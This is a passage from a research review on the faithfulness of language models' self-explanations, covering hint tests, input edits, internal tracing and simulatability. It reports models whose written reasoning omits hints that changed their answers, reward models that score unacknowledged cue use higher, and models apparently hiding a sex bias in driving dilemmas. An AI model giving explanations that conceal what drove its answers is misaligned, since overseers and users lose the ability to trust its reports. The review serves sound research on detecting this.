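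*Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (2026) describes a case close to the coin toss. In its simulations, groups of language models made decisions and gave reasons for them. A program drew each action at random from the probabilities for that decision, separately from the text the model had written. In about 93,000 decisions where other models could see the reasons, the action contradicted the text 27 per cent of the time. The program discarded the contradictory reasons and in many cases had the model write new ones to fit the action. About 10,000 decisions ended up with these replacement reasons, which cannot have caused the actions because they were written after the draw.

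A model can write an explanation from the question and answer alone, but this doesn't mean it always does. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* that language models have no access to the processes that generate their outputs. This seems too strong, because a language model writes each new word using the internal states it computed for earlier words, including states that went into the answer. Whether these states carry traces of the original calculation into the explanation is a question about privileged access, meaning information about its own workings that a model has and an outside observer lacks.

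### How a model added 36 and 59

The clearest example of a mismatch comes from simple arithmetic. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59, and it correctly answered 95. When they asked how it had got that, it described the method children learn at school. The tracing showed a different one:

| Part of the answer | What the model described | What the tracing showed |
|---|---|---|
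| The final 5 | 6 + 9 = 15 | A memorised link from "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" to "the sum ends in 5" |
| The 9 in front | Carry the 1, then 3 + 5 + 1 = 9 | A rough estimate that the sum is near 92 |

The model worked out the estimate and the last digit in parallel, then combined them. The estimate can be crude because numbers ending in 5 are ten apart. If the estimate is 92, the nearest is 95 and the next nearest is 85. Nothing in the traced steps corresponds to carrying a 1. The model's description is about right for the last digit, where it did use a memorised fact about 6 and 9, but wrong for the rest.

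Lindsey and colleagues traced the 95 again within the conversation that contained the explanation and found the same features. They also tested whether the memorised link affects what the model writes. The feature for that link is also active when the model predicts the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which means adding 36 to 1959. When they replaced it with the feature for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998.

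This is one model from 2024, and the tracing method captures only part of what happens inside it. But other models don't seem to add by the school method either. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix. They propose that the models add using a "Clock" algorithm, which resembles turning a hand around a dial. On a dial with ten positions, a hand at 6 that moves forward 9 positions ends at 5.

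Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the different ways the model learned to explain sums and to do them. It learned to explain them by imitating its training text, where people carry the 1. But it learned to do them through training that adjusted its parameters until the answers came out right, which produced a method nobody had written down for it. The model can therefore match the explanations in its training text and get the right answer while describing a method it doesn't use.

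### People's reports of their own reasons

People also give wrong accounts of why they did something. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 passers-by to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned its position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered. In another experiment, students memorised word pairs such as "ocean" and "moon", which made them more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. When asked why, they gave reasons like "My mother uses Tide".

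Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people answer such questions from general theories about what causes what, without consulting any memory of the process. Their best evidence is that outsiders who had only read about an experiment predicted much the same influences as the participants reported. On this view, people are right about themselves only when the real cause is one that anybody would expect. Nisbett and Wilson also admitted that the shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly, and that a shopper whom the position influenced may have had other, more important reasons as well.

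The addition case is similar, because anyone who looked at 36 + 59 = 95 would have guessed that the model carried the 1. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) compares language models' explanations to confabulation, in which patients with certain brain injuries give false explanations that they sincerely believe. The comparison is reasonable for the text that models produce, but it doesn't extend to sincere belief, because a model can produce such text whether or not it believes anything.

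The theories also differ in where they come from. A person who says she carried the 1 is describing a method that people use, and she may well have used it. The model's explanation applies an account of how people add to a different kind of calculation. Nisbett and Wilson could only compare groups, so they could not tell which shoppers the position had swayed. With a model, researchers can rerun the same question with one thing changed, or trace the calculation. Nisbett and Wilson's findings about people are a good reason to run those tests, but they are not evidence of how the tests will turn out.

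### A second model as the explainer

A developer can also have a different model write the explanation. Like Nisbett and Wilson's outsiders, that model at first has only the input and the output, and must infer what connects them. It needs some further source of information about the model it is explaining.

*RewardExplainer* (2026) trains one model to explain another, using experiments on the model being explained. That model is a reward model, which scores chatbot responses for use in training. The explainer writes an explanation of why the reward model preferred one response to another. The system then alters the responses, checks how the reward model's preference changes, and trains the explainer to write explanations that fit the results. After this training, the explanations did better on such checks and were more useful for predicting the reward model's preferences.

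This connects the explanation to the reward model's behaviour, which isn't the same as its internal steps. If a developer trained an explainer of Claude's addition this way, the explanation "it carries the 1" would do very well, because carrying always gives the right sum.

The second model can instead turn the output of another explanation method, such as scores for the features of an input, into plain language. The text is then at most as faithful as the scores. Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that the model may read too much into the scores, leave some out or invent causes, and they recommend a separate step to check the text against the scores.

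### What training rewards

Besides training a chatbot to imitate human text, developers usually train it on human preferences. People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict which one they will prefer, and further training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Kim and colleagues think this is probably why chatbots offer explanations by default, since people tend to prefer longer and more detailed answers. Herrewijnen and colleagues add that chatbots tend to flatter users by agreeing with them, and that users more readily accept an explanation that fits what they already believe.

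Neither the people nor the reward model can see the calculation behind a response, so they can't reward a response for matching it. *Truthful or Fabricated?* (2025) tested a reward model on responses to prompts that contained a cue to the answer but discouraged using it. A response that used the cue appeared to break the instructions only if it admitted doing so. On average, the reward model gave higher scores to responses that did not acknowledge the cue. Training on those scores would teach a model not to mention the cue even when it had influenced the answer.

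An explanation can be both convincing and faithful if the reason it gives is the one that produced the answer. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the case of a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, a headache and pain under the ribs, and asked which other symptom to check for. It answered "visual disturbances" and explained that the case suggested preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The prompt didn't contain that word, but features for preeclampsia were active before the model answered. When the researchers suppressed them, the model instead suggested asking about loss of appetite, which would point to a gallbladder or bile duct problem. So the explanation named a diagnosis that had affected the answer.

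The result was less clear for a man of 45 with fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles. The model suggested asking about chest pain and gave as one reason that it could point to something life-threatening. The reason is sensible, but Lindsey and colleagues couldn't tell from the tracing whether it had played any part in the model's suggestion.

Developers can also train a model so that its written reasoning is more closely linked to its answer. *Monitorability Is Trainable* describes a method that makes visible reasoning more informative about the model's output, without rewarding the model for satisfying a reader. On three benchmarks, monitoring systems that read the reasoning predicted safety-related behaviour better after this training. The method also made the written reasoning affect what the model did more often.

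## How can a stated reason be tested?

Most researchers test a stated reason by changing the input, running the model again, and checking whether the explanation mentions whatever made the answer change. Researchers can also trace the calculation inside the model, as Lindsey and colleagues did for 36 + 59, but this is slow and requires access to the model's internal activity.

### Adding a hint

Turpin and colleagues introduced the best-known version of this test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They added cues to multiple-choice prompts, such as a suggested answer or a set of worked examples in which the right answer was always (A). Models followed the cues, but their visible reasoning justified the answers on other grounds.

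Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a test of this kind on 12 models with openly available weights. Each model first answered 498 exam questions without a hint. It then answered every question six more times, each time with a different hint towards the same wrong option. The hints included claims that a Stanford professor thought that option was correct, that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation, and that it came from an answer key obtained without permission. If the model switched to the hinted option, Young counted the hint as having influenced it, and only then checked whether the visible reasoning acknowledged the hint.

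The doctor could test her heart disease model in the same way. Suppose she takes 200 patients and adds a sentence to each description, saying that a colleague suspects the opposite of the model's first answer. The results might look like this:

| | Explanation mentions the colleague | Explanation doesn't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model switches its answer | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Model keeps its answer | 30 | 120 | 150 |

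The colleague's opinion changed 50 answers, and the model's explanations mentioned the opinion for 20 of them, so the acknowledgement rate is 40 per cent. The rate leaves out the other 150 patients, though the opinion may have made the model less confident about some of them.

*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) describes a score that includes cases without a switch, such as the 150 here, and counts only an unmentioned switch as a failure. The score here is 170 out of 200, or 85 per cent. A model that switched only four times and never mentioned the colleague would score 98 per cent despite failing on every switch, so the paper also reports the rate among switches alone.

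In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues applied the hint test to two reasoning models, which write long visible reasoning before they answer. Young reports that when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39 per cent. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that acknowledged it. When further training made models exploit hints more often, their reasoning acknowledged the hints less than 2 per cent of the time.

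Young's models had higher rates, but the rates depended heavily on the model and on the method of judging:

| Model | Acknowledged, with Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | Acknowledged, by keyword search and then three other judges |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 90% | 98% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 95% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81% | 72% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 75% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75% | 95% |
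| MiniMax-M2.5 | 73% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68% | 99% |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 63% | 75% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 61% | 67% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 57% | 80% |
| QwQ-32B | 56% | 67% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 40% | 37% |
| All 10,276 switches | 70% | 83% |

The keyword search counted any mention of the hint, whereas the Claude judge assessed whether the reasoning depended on it. For the professor hint, the keyword search gave a rate of 97 per cent and the judge 54 per cent. Presumably many models named the professor and then argued for the option as if on its merits. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 is also nearly twice the earlier one, which Young attributes to blunter hints, a looser criterion and possible updates to the model. Rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare.

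Acknowledgement also varied with the kind of hint. By the Claude judge's count, models acknowledged the stolen answer key 79 per cent of the time, but their own supposed earlier answer only 36 per cent. Users who see only the final response are less likely to learn about the hint. In a rougher count by keywords, the visible reasoning mentioned the hint in about 88 per cent of cases and the final response in 29 per cent. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 and 0 per cent. Young takes this as a sign that models suppress the acknowledgement, though a short final response leaves out most of the reasoning anyway.

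Some of the switches may also have happened by chance. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that the same model can answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next. Young used settings meant to prevent this, but ran each question only once without a hint. If a model's answer varied between two options and happened to match the hint, the hint had no influence for its reasoning to mention. Running each question several times without the hint would show how often the answer changes by chance.

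### Incomplete or unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that visible reasoning should not be called unfaithful merely because it omits the hint, since it may just be incomplete. In their own hint tests on three small models, at least 80 per cent of the reasoning failed. They then tested the failures in other ways, including replacing the reasoning with three dots. If the answer changed, the reasoning had contributed to the original answer. It changed in more than 20 per cent of cases in many settings, and in 60 per cent in one.

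Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many replies to each question and estimated the chance that at least one of k replies that followed the hint would mention it. With the professor hint and 16 replies, this chance was close to 90 per cent for one model and below 50 per cent for the other two. When the hint was metadata or black squares beside an option, extra replies made little difference. They conclude that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness. But the doctor normally reads one reply, and a model that mentioned the professor in only one reply out of seven would still have about a 90 per cent chance of mentioning the professor at least once in 16 replies.

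Their best evidence comes from swapping the reasoning between prompts. Let x be the question, x_h the question with the hint, c the reasoning the model wrote without the hint, and c_h the reasoning it wrote with the hint. If p is the probability of the hinted answer, then

direct effect = p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)

The indirect effect measures how the answer changes when the hint is removed from the prompt but the model continues from reasoning it wrote with the hint there. With the professor hint, that reasoning made the hinted answer more probable for all three models, even when it didn't mention the professor. So the hint changed the answer partly through the reasoning, which was not just a justification added afterwards.

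This doesn't make the reasoning a good explanation. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes causal faithfulness, where the answer depends on the written reasoning, from explanatory faithfulness, where the text describes what produced the answer. When Claude 3.5 Haiku worked backwards from a user's figure for a cosine, its written steps did lead to its answer, but a reader would not have learned that the steps came from the user's figure. The swapping experiment measures causal faithfulness, so it doesn't show whether the reasoning has the explanatory faithfulness the doctor needs.

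Zaman and Srivastava's figures also depend on a model that was poor at detecting whether the reasoning mentioned the hint. It found only 31 per cent of the real mentions, and only 36 per cent of the mentions it reported were real. They therefore repeated two of their checks on reasoning that contained none of the hint's words, and the findings held.

### Inserting words

Questions rarely include a professor's opinion. Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, made smaller changes. They inserted words into the input until the model's answer changed, then checked whether the new explanation contained any of the inserted words. In one example, the model had to say whether a description of a man in a black suit implied, contradicted or was neutral toward "A tall person in a suit". It answered "neutral". When they changed the sentence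 to "A tall person in a blue suit", it reasonably switched to "contradiction", but its explanation, "A man is not a tall person", did not mention "blue".

The researchers tried inserting random adjectives and adverbs, as well as words chosen by a network trained to find effective insertions. Using both methods, they found an insertion that changed the model's answer but that its explanation didn't mention for up to 37 per cent of the sentence pairs in e-SNLI. On two sets of common-sense questions, they found one for up to 52 and 59 per cent. One of the researchers also read 800 explanations to check whether the models had paraphrased the inserted words, and found no case where they had.

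The same paper's second test turns the explanation into a new input. In one example, a model answered "neutral" and explained, "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat." When the researchers gave it "People are talking" and "They are having a chat" as a new pair, it answered "entailment", so the stated reason was not enough to produce the original answer. On one dataset, up to 40 per cent of explanations failed this test. The test only works if explanations follow a predictable pattern, and Atanasova and colleagues could not build it for the third dataset.

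A model can pass the insertion test by repeating the whole input as its explanation, because it then never omits an inserted word. Siegel and colleagues pointed this out in 2024 and proposed measuring whether explanations mention influential words more often than unimportant ones. They also replaced the yes-or-no question of whether the answer changed with the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the changes in the probabilities of all the possible answers:

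TVD = ½ Σ |P(answer before) − P(answer after)|

The older test counts an inserted word as having an effect only if it changes the model's top answer. It would therefore count a rise in an answer's probability from 49 to 51 per cent that put it first, but ignore a rise from 1 to 49 per cent that left another answer ahead. In one of Siegel and colleagues' examples, the model reads about a carriage pulled by four horses and must judge the claim that the horses are scrawny. Adding "joyous" to describe the horses cut the probability of "neutral" from 75 to 5 per cent and raised "contradiction" from 24 to 94 per cent, a distance of 0.7 between the two predictions. The explanation was "The horses are joyous, so they are not scrawny", which is poor logic but includes the word that changed the prediction.

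The final score is the correlation between this distance and whether the explanation mentions the word. This score can give a very different result from counting omissions. The biggest model tested, Llama 2 70B, omitted influential words 24 per cent of the time on a set of common-sense questions and 29 per cent of the time on e-SNLI. But on the common-sense questions it repeated much of the input whether or not the words mattered, and the correlation was only 0.08, compared with 0.41 on e-SNLI.

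The doctor's invented figures illustrate the same problem. For a table with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the correlation is

φ = (ad − bc) / √((a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d))

The four counts for her model (20, 30, 30 and 120) give a correlation of 0.2. A wordier model might mention the colleague for 45 of the 50 patients where his opinion changed the answer and for 105 of the 150 where it didn't. Its acknowledgement rate would be 90 per cent instead of 40, but its correlation would still be 0.2.

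Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) later proved, in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, that a model whose mentions are unrelated to a word's influence can get a perfect score on the insertion test but no better than zero on the correlation. They also found that the correlation favours brief explanations when few insertions change the answer. In one dataset, only 1.4 per cent of insertions changed a large Qwen model's answer, so needless mentions easily outnumbered useful ones. They therefore asked each model for explanations of several lengths and measured how well its mentions separated influential words from the rest. On this measure, larger models did better than smaller ones of the same family. The tasks involved common sense, where a sensible justification probably matches the model's real reasons, and Siegel and colleagues warn that the result may not hold where a model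 has an incentive to hide its reasons.

### Deleting words and changing concepts

One way to test a stated reason is to delete the words that a model lists as important for its answer. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, reason that the model should no longer be able to give that answer without those words. They also tested counterfactual explanations, in which the model edits the text to change its own answer and then answers again using the edited text. No type of explanation was best for every model. When the task was to judge whether a text was positive or negative, counterfactuals did best with Llama 2, lists of important words with Mistral, and deletions chosen by the model with Falcon 40B.

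*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) applies a similar procedure to ordinary written explanations. The model answers the question from its explanation alone, edits the explanation as little as possible so that the answer should change, and then answers again from the edited version. If the answer doesn't change as expected, the model was wrong about what its answer depends on.

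Siegel and colleagues note that some of these tests can be gamed too, since nothing limits how many words a model may call important. If it names every word, removing them all will almost certainly remove the answer. Herrewijnen and colleagues raise the opposite problem: a language model may keep giving the same answer after the important words are gone, because it can guess from the remaining words or from background knowledge. It also sometimes refuses to answer when the text is full of gaps.

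Single words are also a poor match for the reasons people give, which are usually about concepts such as a patient's blood pressure. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton and colleagues (2025) therefore change concepts and compare those the explanations present as important with those that actually change the answers. In the heart disease case, that could mean changing the patient's blood pressure from normal to high and nothing else.

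Mayne and colleagues criticise changing one concept at a time because a model may respond to combinations. For example, high blood pressure might affect its answer only when the patient is older. They also report that this approach produced medically inconsistent patients when they applied it to breast cancer records. A model's answer about an impossible patient is weak evidence of how it handles real ones, so their own method takes its altered cases from real data.

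### Checking the reason inside the model

The tests so far compare inputs with outputs. *NeuroFaith* (Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for the stated reason in the model's internal activity. A second language model picks out the concepts that the explanation presents as reasons. The researchers check whether each concept is present in the relevant part of the network, or whether it affects the answer. The explanation's score is the share of its concepts that pass.

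They used the check for presence on questions that need two steps, such as which country the director of the film *Persona* comes from. The explanation should name Ingmar Bergman as the link between *Persona* and Sweden. To see whether the model's processing also involved Bergman, they used a tool that translates hidden states into words and looked for his name. When the largest Gemma 2 model answered correctly, they found the person or thing named in its explanation 69 per cent of the time. For a Mistral model, the figure was 51 per cent when it answered correctly and 33 per cent when it answered wrongly.

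Bhan and colleagues found the correct link in only 48 to 65 per cent of the right answers, depending on the model. They suggest that models sometimes go straight from *Persona* to Sweden, in which case an explanation that mentions Bergman is factually correct but doesn't describe how the model reached its answer. The tool may also have missed Bergman in some cases. And finding him in the hidden states does not prove that the answer depended on him.

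The researchers directly tested whether a model's classifications of news articles and legal texts depended on the concepts in its explanations. They averaged the model's hidden states separately for texts with and without a given concept, and took the difference between the two averages as the concept's direction. They then removed increasing amounts of that direction from the model's hidden state and measured how the probability of the answer changed. When the models classified news articles correctly, between 55 and 96 per cent of the concepts in their explanations affected that probability, and the middle-sized of three Gemma models did best. These figures cover only texts whose concepts the researchers could detect reliably inside the model.

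NeuroFaith finds stated reasons that had no effect on the answer, while a hint test finds reasons that the explanation leaves out. The paragraph about the man's normal ECG, exercise test and blood pressure could get full marks on NeuroFaith if all three affected the answer, even though the paragraph omits his age.

### Faithfulness or self-consistency?

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that tests of inputs and outputs measure self-consistency, or whether a model's outputs fit together, rather than faithfulness. They consider self-consistency necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, because a model could produce its answers and its explanations by separate processes that happen to agree.

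They support the argument by running eight existing tests on the same 11 models and five tasks. On e-SNLI, the share of one Llama 2 model's explanations rated faithful ranged from 1 to 65 per cent, depending on the test. The clearest example is GPT-2, a weak model that hardly responded to any change. Because it never switched its answer, it scored 100 per cent on the hint test and 0 per cent on the tests that cut short or corrupt its reasoning.

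Parcalabescu and Frank's alternative, CC-SHAP, compares how much each input word contributes to the answer with how much it contributes to the explanation. To estimate a word's contribution, they hide different combinations of the other words and average the difference the word makes to the output. This method needs no inserted hints or judge, but they say that it too measures self-consistency. A model could rely on "36" and "59" to the same degree when adding them as when explaining the sum, and still describe carrying a 1 that it never carried.

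Siegel and colleagues replied in 2024 that input tests do provide information about the model's reasoning. If inserting a word changes the probabilities of the answers, the answer depends on that word in that context, and an explanation may or may not reflect that. They add that looking inside a model does not guarantee a sound test. One method for finding what a model "knows" from its internal activity later turned out to detect features that were often unrelated to knowledge.

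Siegel and colleagues' reply seems right when an explanation fails an input test, because the researchers have found a real dependence that the explanation doesn't report. Parcalabescu and Frank's objection seems to apply to explanations that pass, since agreement between outputs doesn't establish how the model produced either of them.

### Do the tests suit today's models?

Mayne and colleagues have a more practical worry, which is that these tests have less to measure as models improve. Hint tests depend on models being easy to mislead, and other tests depend on models making reasoning errors. The researchers cite Anthropic's statement, in its documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, that it had no viable dedicated evaluations for the faithfulness of reasoning.

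Young's results suggest that this had not yet happened to open-weight models by early 2026. On average, the hints changed between 20 and 45 per cent of each model's answers. Qwen3.5-27B, one of the newer models, changed its answers most often, and even the most accurate of the 12 followed the hints more than a quarter of the time. The hints were blunt, though, and the best closed models may well resist them. Testers could still detect some influence by measuring shifts in probability instead of changed answers, but companies don't always make those probabilities available.

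Herrewijnen and colleagues, in their position paper of July 2026, go further and argue that existing tests are unsuitable for self-explanations. They start from three assumptions that Jacovi and Goldberg had found behind tests of faithfulness:

- Two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. But one language model can give different answers and explanations to the same prompt.
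- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs only if its reasoning is similar. But a missing comma can change a language model's answer.
- Some parts of an input matter more than others, and each contributes independently. But a language model may rely on what it learned in training and ignore the input.

Researchers can deal with the first problem by repeating each run, and with part of the second by comparing meaningful edits with trivial ones. If removing commas changes as many answers as adding a colleague's opinion does, the test has not isolated the effect of the opinion. The third problem is less serious than it looks because, as Herrewijnen and colleagues concede, if an answer stays the same when the words that supposedly produced it are removed, that can be evidence against the explanation.

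If a comma changed the model's answer, a complete explanation would have to mention it, but a doctor wouldn't want an explanation that listed every such detail. People have to decide which omissions matter, because the tests can't determine that.

Herrewijnen and colleagues propose that researchers also judge self-explanations by their actionability, or how much they help people make informed decisions and act on them. For instance, a model could list the evidence for and against each diagnosis and leave the decision to the doctor. Researchers would then measure whether she decides more accurately, how long she takes and how often she wrongly overrides the model. The paper reports no such experiments.

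The proposal is sensible, but tests of faithfulness are still needed. Herrewijnen and colleagues themselves regard actionability as a complement to such tests, because nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. That seems too strict for their own example, since correct medical evidence can help the doctor even if it played no part in the model's answer. But she can't learn from correct medical arguments whether the model used something it shouldn't have, such as her colleague's guess.

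### What a failed test proves

Suppose the model's answer changes with the colleague's opinion, but the explanation doesn't mention him. If the change wasn't due to chance and the judge read the explanation correctly, the explanation left out something the answer depended on. The ECG and the blood pressure may still have played a part, and the model may not have been hiding anything.

An explanation that omits the word that changed a model's answer may still describe part of its reasoning correctly. In the 2025 study by Siegel and colleagues, a text described an older man sweeping the ground while someone else entered a building, and a Qwen model had to judge whether the man was outdoors. It first gave "neutral" a probability of 99.8 per cent. When the text was changed to call the building "greyish", the model gave "entailment" 93.8 per cent and explained that sweeping the ground implies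 being outdoors. Siegel and colleagues call this unfaithful because the explanation gives no sign that "greyish" mattered. Atanasova and colleagues acknowledge that in such cases the new word may shift the model's attention to a different part of the text. Perhaps the model did come to rely on the sweeping, and the explanation left out only what triggered the change.

A passed test proves less than a failed one because it covers only the factor that the researchers chose to change. The explanation may mention that factor only because it repeats most of the input, and it may omit other factors that nobody tested. A better search might also have found a failure. If none of 100 randomly chosen edits changes the answer without the explanation mentioning it, the true failure rate for edits of that kind could still be about 3 per cent, and the rate for other kinds is unknown. The doctor's model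 could mention her colleague's opinion every time it changed the answer but never mention that a patient's age changed it too, and she would have to vary the age to find out.

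## Do self-explanations reveal how a model will behave?

A hint test checks whether an explanation leaves out something that influenced the model's answer, while a simulatability test checks whether reading the explanation helps someone predict the model's other answers.

### Predicting the next answer

Mayne and colleagues turned this idea into a measurement. A reference model answers a question and explains its answer. A second model, the predictor, reads the question, the answer and a slightly different question, and predicts how the reference model will answer the new one. It also makes the prediction with the explanation in view. The reference model then answers the new question, which settles whether the predictions were right. Over many pairs of questions, the normalized simulatability gain (NSG) is

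NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise the predictor's accuracy from 0.70 to 0.79, the gain is 0.09 out of a possible 0.30, so the NSG is 30 per cent. An equal rise from 0.90 to 0.99 would give an NSG of 90 per cent, because only 0.10 was left to gain. The NSG is 0 if explanations don't change the predictor's accuracy and negative if they lower it.

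The test works only if the explanation could help the predictor answer the second question. In an example from earlier research, a model says that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea and explains its answer by comparing their weights. If the second question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, the predictor has to guess what weight the model would give for a dollar bill, and the explanation can't help with that. Mayne and colleagues therefore took both questions from the same real dataset and let at most two details differ, such as a patient's age and cholesterol. They used 1,000 pairs from each of seven datasets. Three were medical (heart disease, diabetes and the return of breast cancer), three covered income, staff turnover and bank marketing, and one consisted of driving dilemmas.

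They tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families and averaged the results over five predictors. Every model's explanations helped, raising accuracy by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points. The NSG ranged from 11 to 37 per cent, so the most useful explanations corrected about a third of the predictors' errors. The benefit varied greatly by subject, with an average NSG of 43 per cent for diabetes but only 6 per cent for the driving dilemmas. The smallest models gave the least useful explanations, but usefulness showed no clear trend with size among the closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

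Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable because the models' answers varied between runs. Mayne and colleagues calculated that a predictor that always knew the model's most likely answer would reach an NSG of 78 per cent for Qwen3-32B and 91 per cent for Gemma 3 27B. With the models' own explanations, the NSG was 36 and 35 per cent respectively, less than half of what was possible.

All five predictors were language models, so they may notice clues that a busy doctor would miss, or overlook medical implications that a doctor would see at once. The small open models also tended to change their prediction when the question changed. An explanation could raise their accuracy just by discouraging this, though the overall result held with other baselines.

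### Explanations that misled every predictor

Mayne and colleagues called an explanation highly misleading if it led all five predictors to the wrong answer. The rate ranged from about 5 to 15 per cent across models. It was highest for the very small Qwen 3 0.6B, at 15.1 per cent, and was 7.7 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 5.8 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash.

In one of the driving dilemmas, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on. It explained that the numbers were equal, so it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. The researchers then swapped the sexes, so going straight on would kill the women. The car should still have gone straight on under the stated principle, but GPT-5.2 chose to swerve into the men. It spared the women both times without giving their sex as a reason. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

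This apparent concealed bias was not typical of the misleading explanations. When the models predicted people's incomes, changing a person's education or occupation made a misleading explanation more likely, but changing race, sex or age did not. In the breast cancer task, changing the radiation therapy detail carried the highest risk of a misleading explanation. Changing the degree of malignancy carried only an average risk, although it affected the models' answers most. Mayne and colleagues think the models mostly had trouble putting into words how they used relevant facts.

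The doctor could not pick out the misleading explanations by reading them. The model's stated confidence might help a little, since in initial experiments the explanations were more useful to predictors when the model expressed higher confidence.

### "I would have answered differently if ..."

A model can also predict its own behavior. It describes a change that would have altered its answer, such as "if the patient were over sixty", instead of listing reasons. Anyone with access to the model can check this prediction by making the change and running the model again. To get it right, the model has to locate its own decision boundary, the line between inputs that get different answers.

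When a model explains its answer by editing the input to change that answer, an edit that is too small has no effect, while one that is too large reveals little about the original decision. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that has classified a short film review as negative because the review calls the film dull and predictable. Asked for a minimal edit that would make the review positive, the model rewrites it to call the film engaging, enjoyable and pleasantly surprising. Almost any classifier would change its answer after this edit, but the edit doesn't show which word decided the model's first answer.

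Two papers from 2025 cast doubt on these explanations. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, by Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, describes self-generated counterfactuals as unreliable in its subtitle. In *Mind the Gap*, Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues tested models of 1 to 70 billion parameters on three classification tasks. The models' explanations largely agreed with human judgement but did not fully match how the models decided, and some counterfactuals failed to change the answer.

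Randl and colleagues also found a remedy. They had the model write several candidate edits with more randomness than usual, reran it on each one, and kept those that changed its answer. If each attempt had an independent 40 per cent chance of success, six attempts would produce at least one working edit 95 per cent of the time. On average the method was 16 times faster than SHAP, a standard way of scoring how much each word contributes. But the method relies on the reruns to show that an edit changes the answer. The model only suggests edits, which another model could also do.

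Kalyvas and colleagues tested ten models on film reviews and on sentence pairs from e-SNLI. The table shows how often a model's own edit changed its answer, averaged over three ways of prompting.

| Task | Family | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Llama 3 | 4% | 89% |
| Film reviews | Qwen 2.5 | 12% | 87% |
| Sentence pairs | Llama 3 | 20% | 88% |
| Sentence pairs | Qwen 2.5 | 51% | 94% |

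Each doubling in model size added about 12 percentage points. Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that larger models are better at finding the evidence behind their own decisions. They may be, but larger models are also better at writing a clearly positive review, which any competent classifier will label positive. The study didn't compare a model's edits with edits by a different model, so it can't separate self-knowledge from knowledge of films and language.

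One prompt told the model to name the words that had decided its answer and then change only those. This usually made the edits overlap more with words that people had marked as evidence. Kalyvas and colleagues argue that the prompt made explanations look better while making them less faithful, but their figures support only the first claim. Averaged over all models and both tasks, the edits changed the answer 63 per cent of the time with this prompt, 62 per cent with a plain prompt, and 65 per cent when the model kept its earlier answer in the same conversation. Compared with the plain prompt, the rate fell most clearly for the three largest Qwen models on film reviews and the smallest Llama model on sentence pairs.

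### Training on single words

Nobody has a collection of true explanations from which a model could learn, so researchers construct substitutes from experiments. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, did this one word at a time. They blanked out each word w of a text in turn and measured how much the probability of the model's answer fell:

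influence(w) = P(answer | whole text) − P(answer | text without w)

If a model classifies "I hate waking up early" as negative, the most influential word would be "hate". The researchers then trained the model to name that word when asked for the most important one. Other versions of the training taught it to blank the word out or replace it with one that suggested a different answer, such as "love". An explanation passed the test if the corresponding edit changed the model's answer.

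The researchers trained two models, of 7 and 13 billion parameters, on three tasks: identifying the mood of tweets, the relation between two sentences, and the topic of news headlines. The pass rate rose in 15 of the 18 combinations of model, task and style. For the larger model on tweets, it rose from 14 to 26 per cent for naming the word and from 30 to 60 per cent for replacing it. Training the models on the correct labels instead gave no comparable gain.

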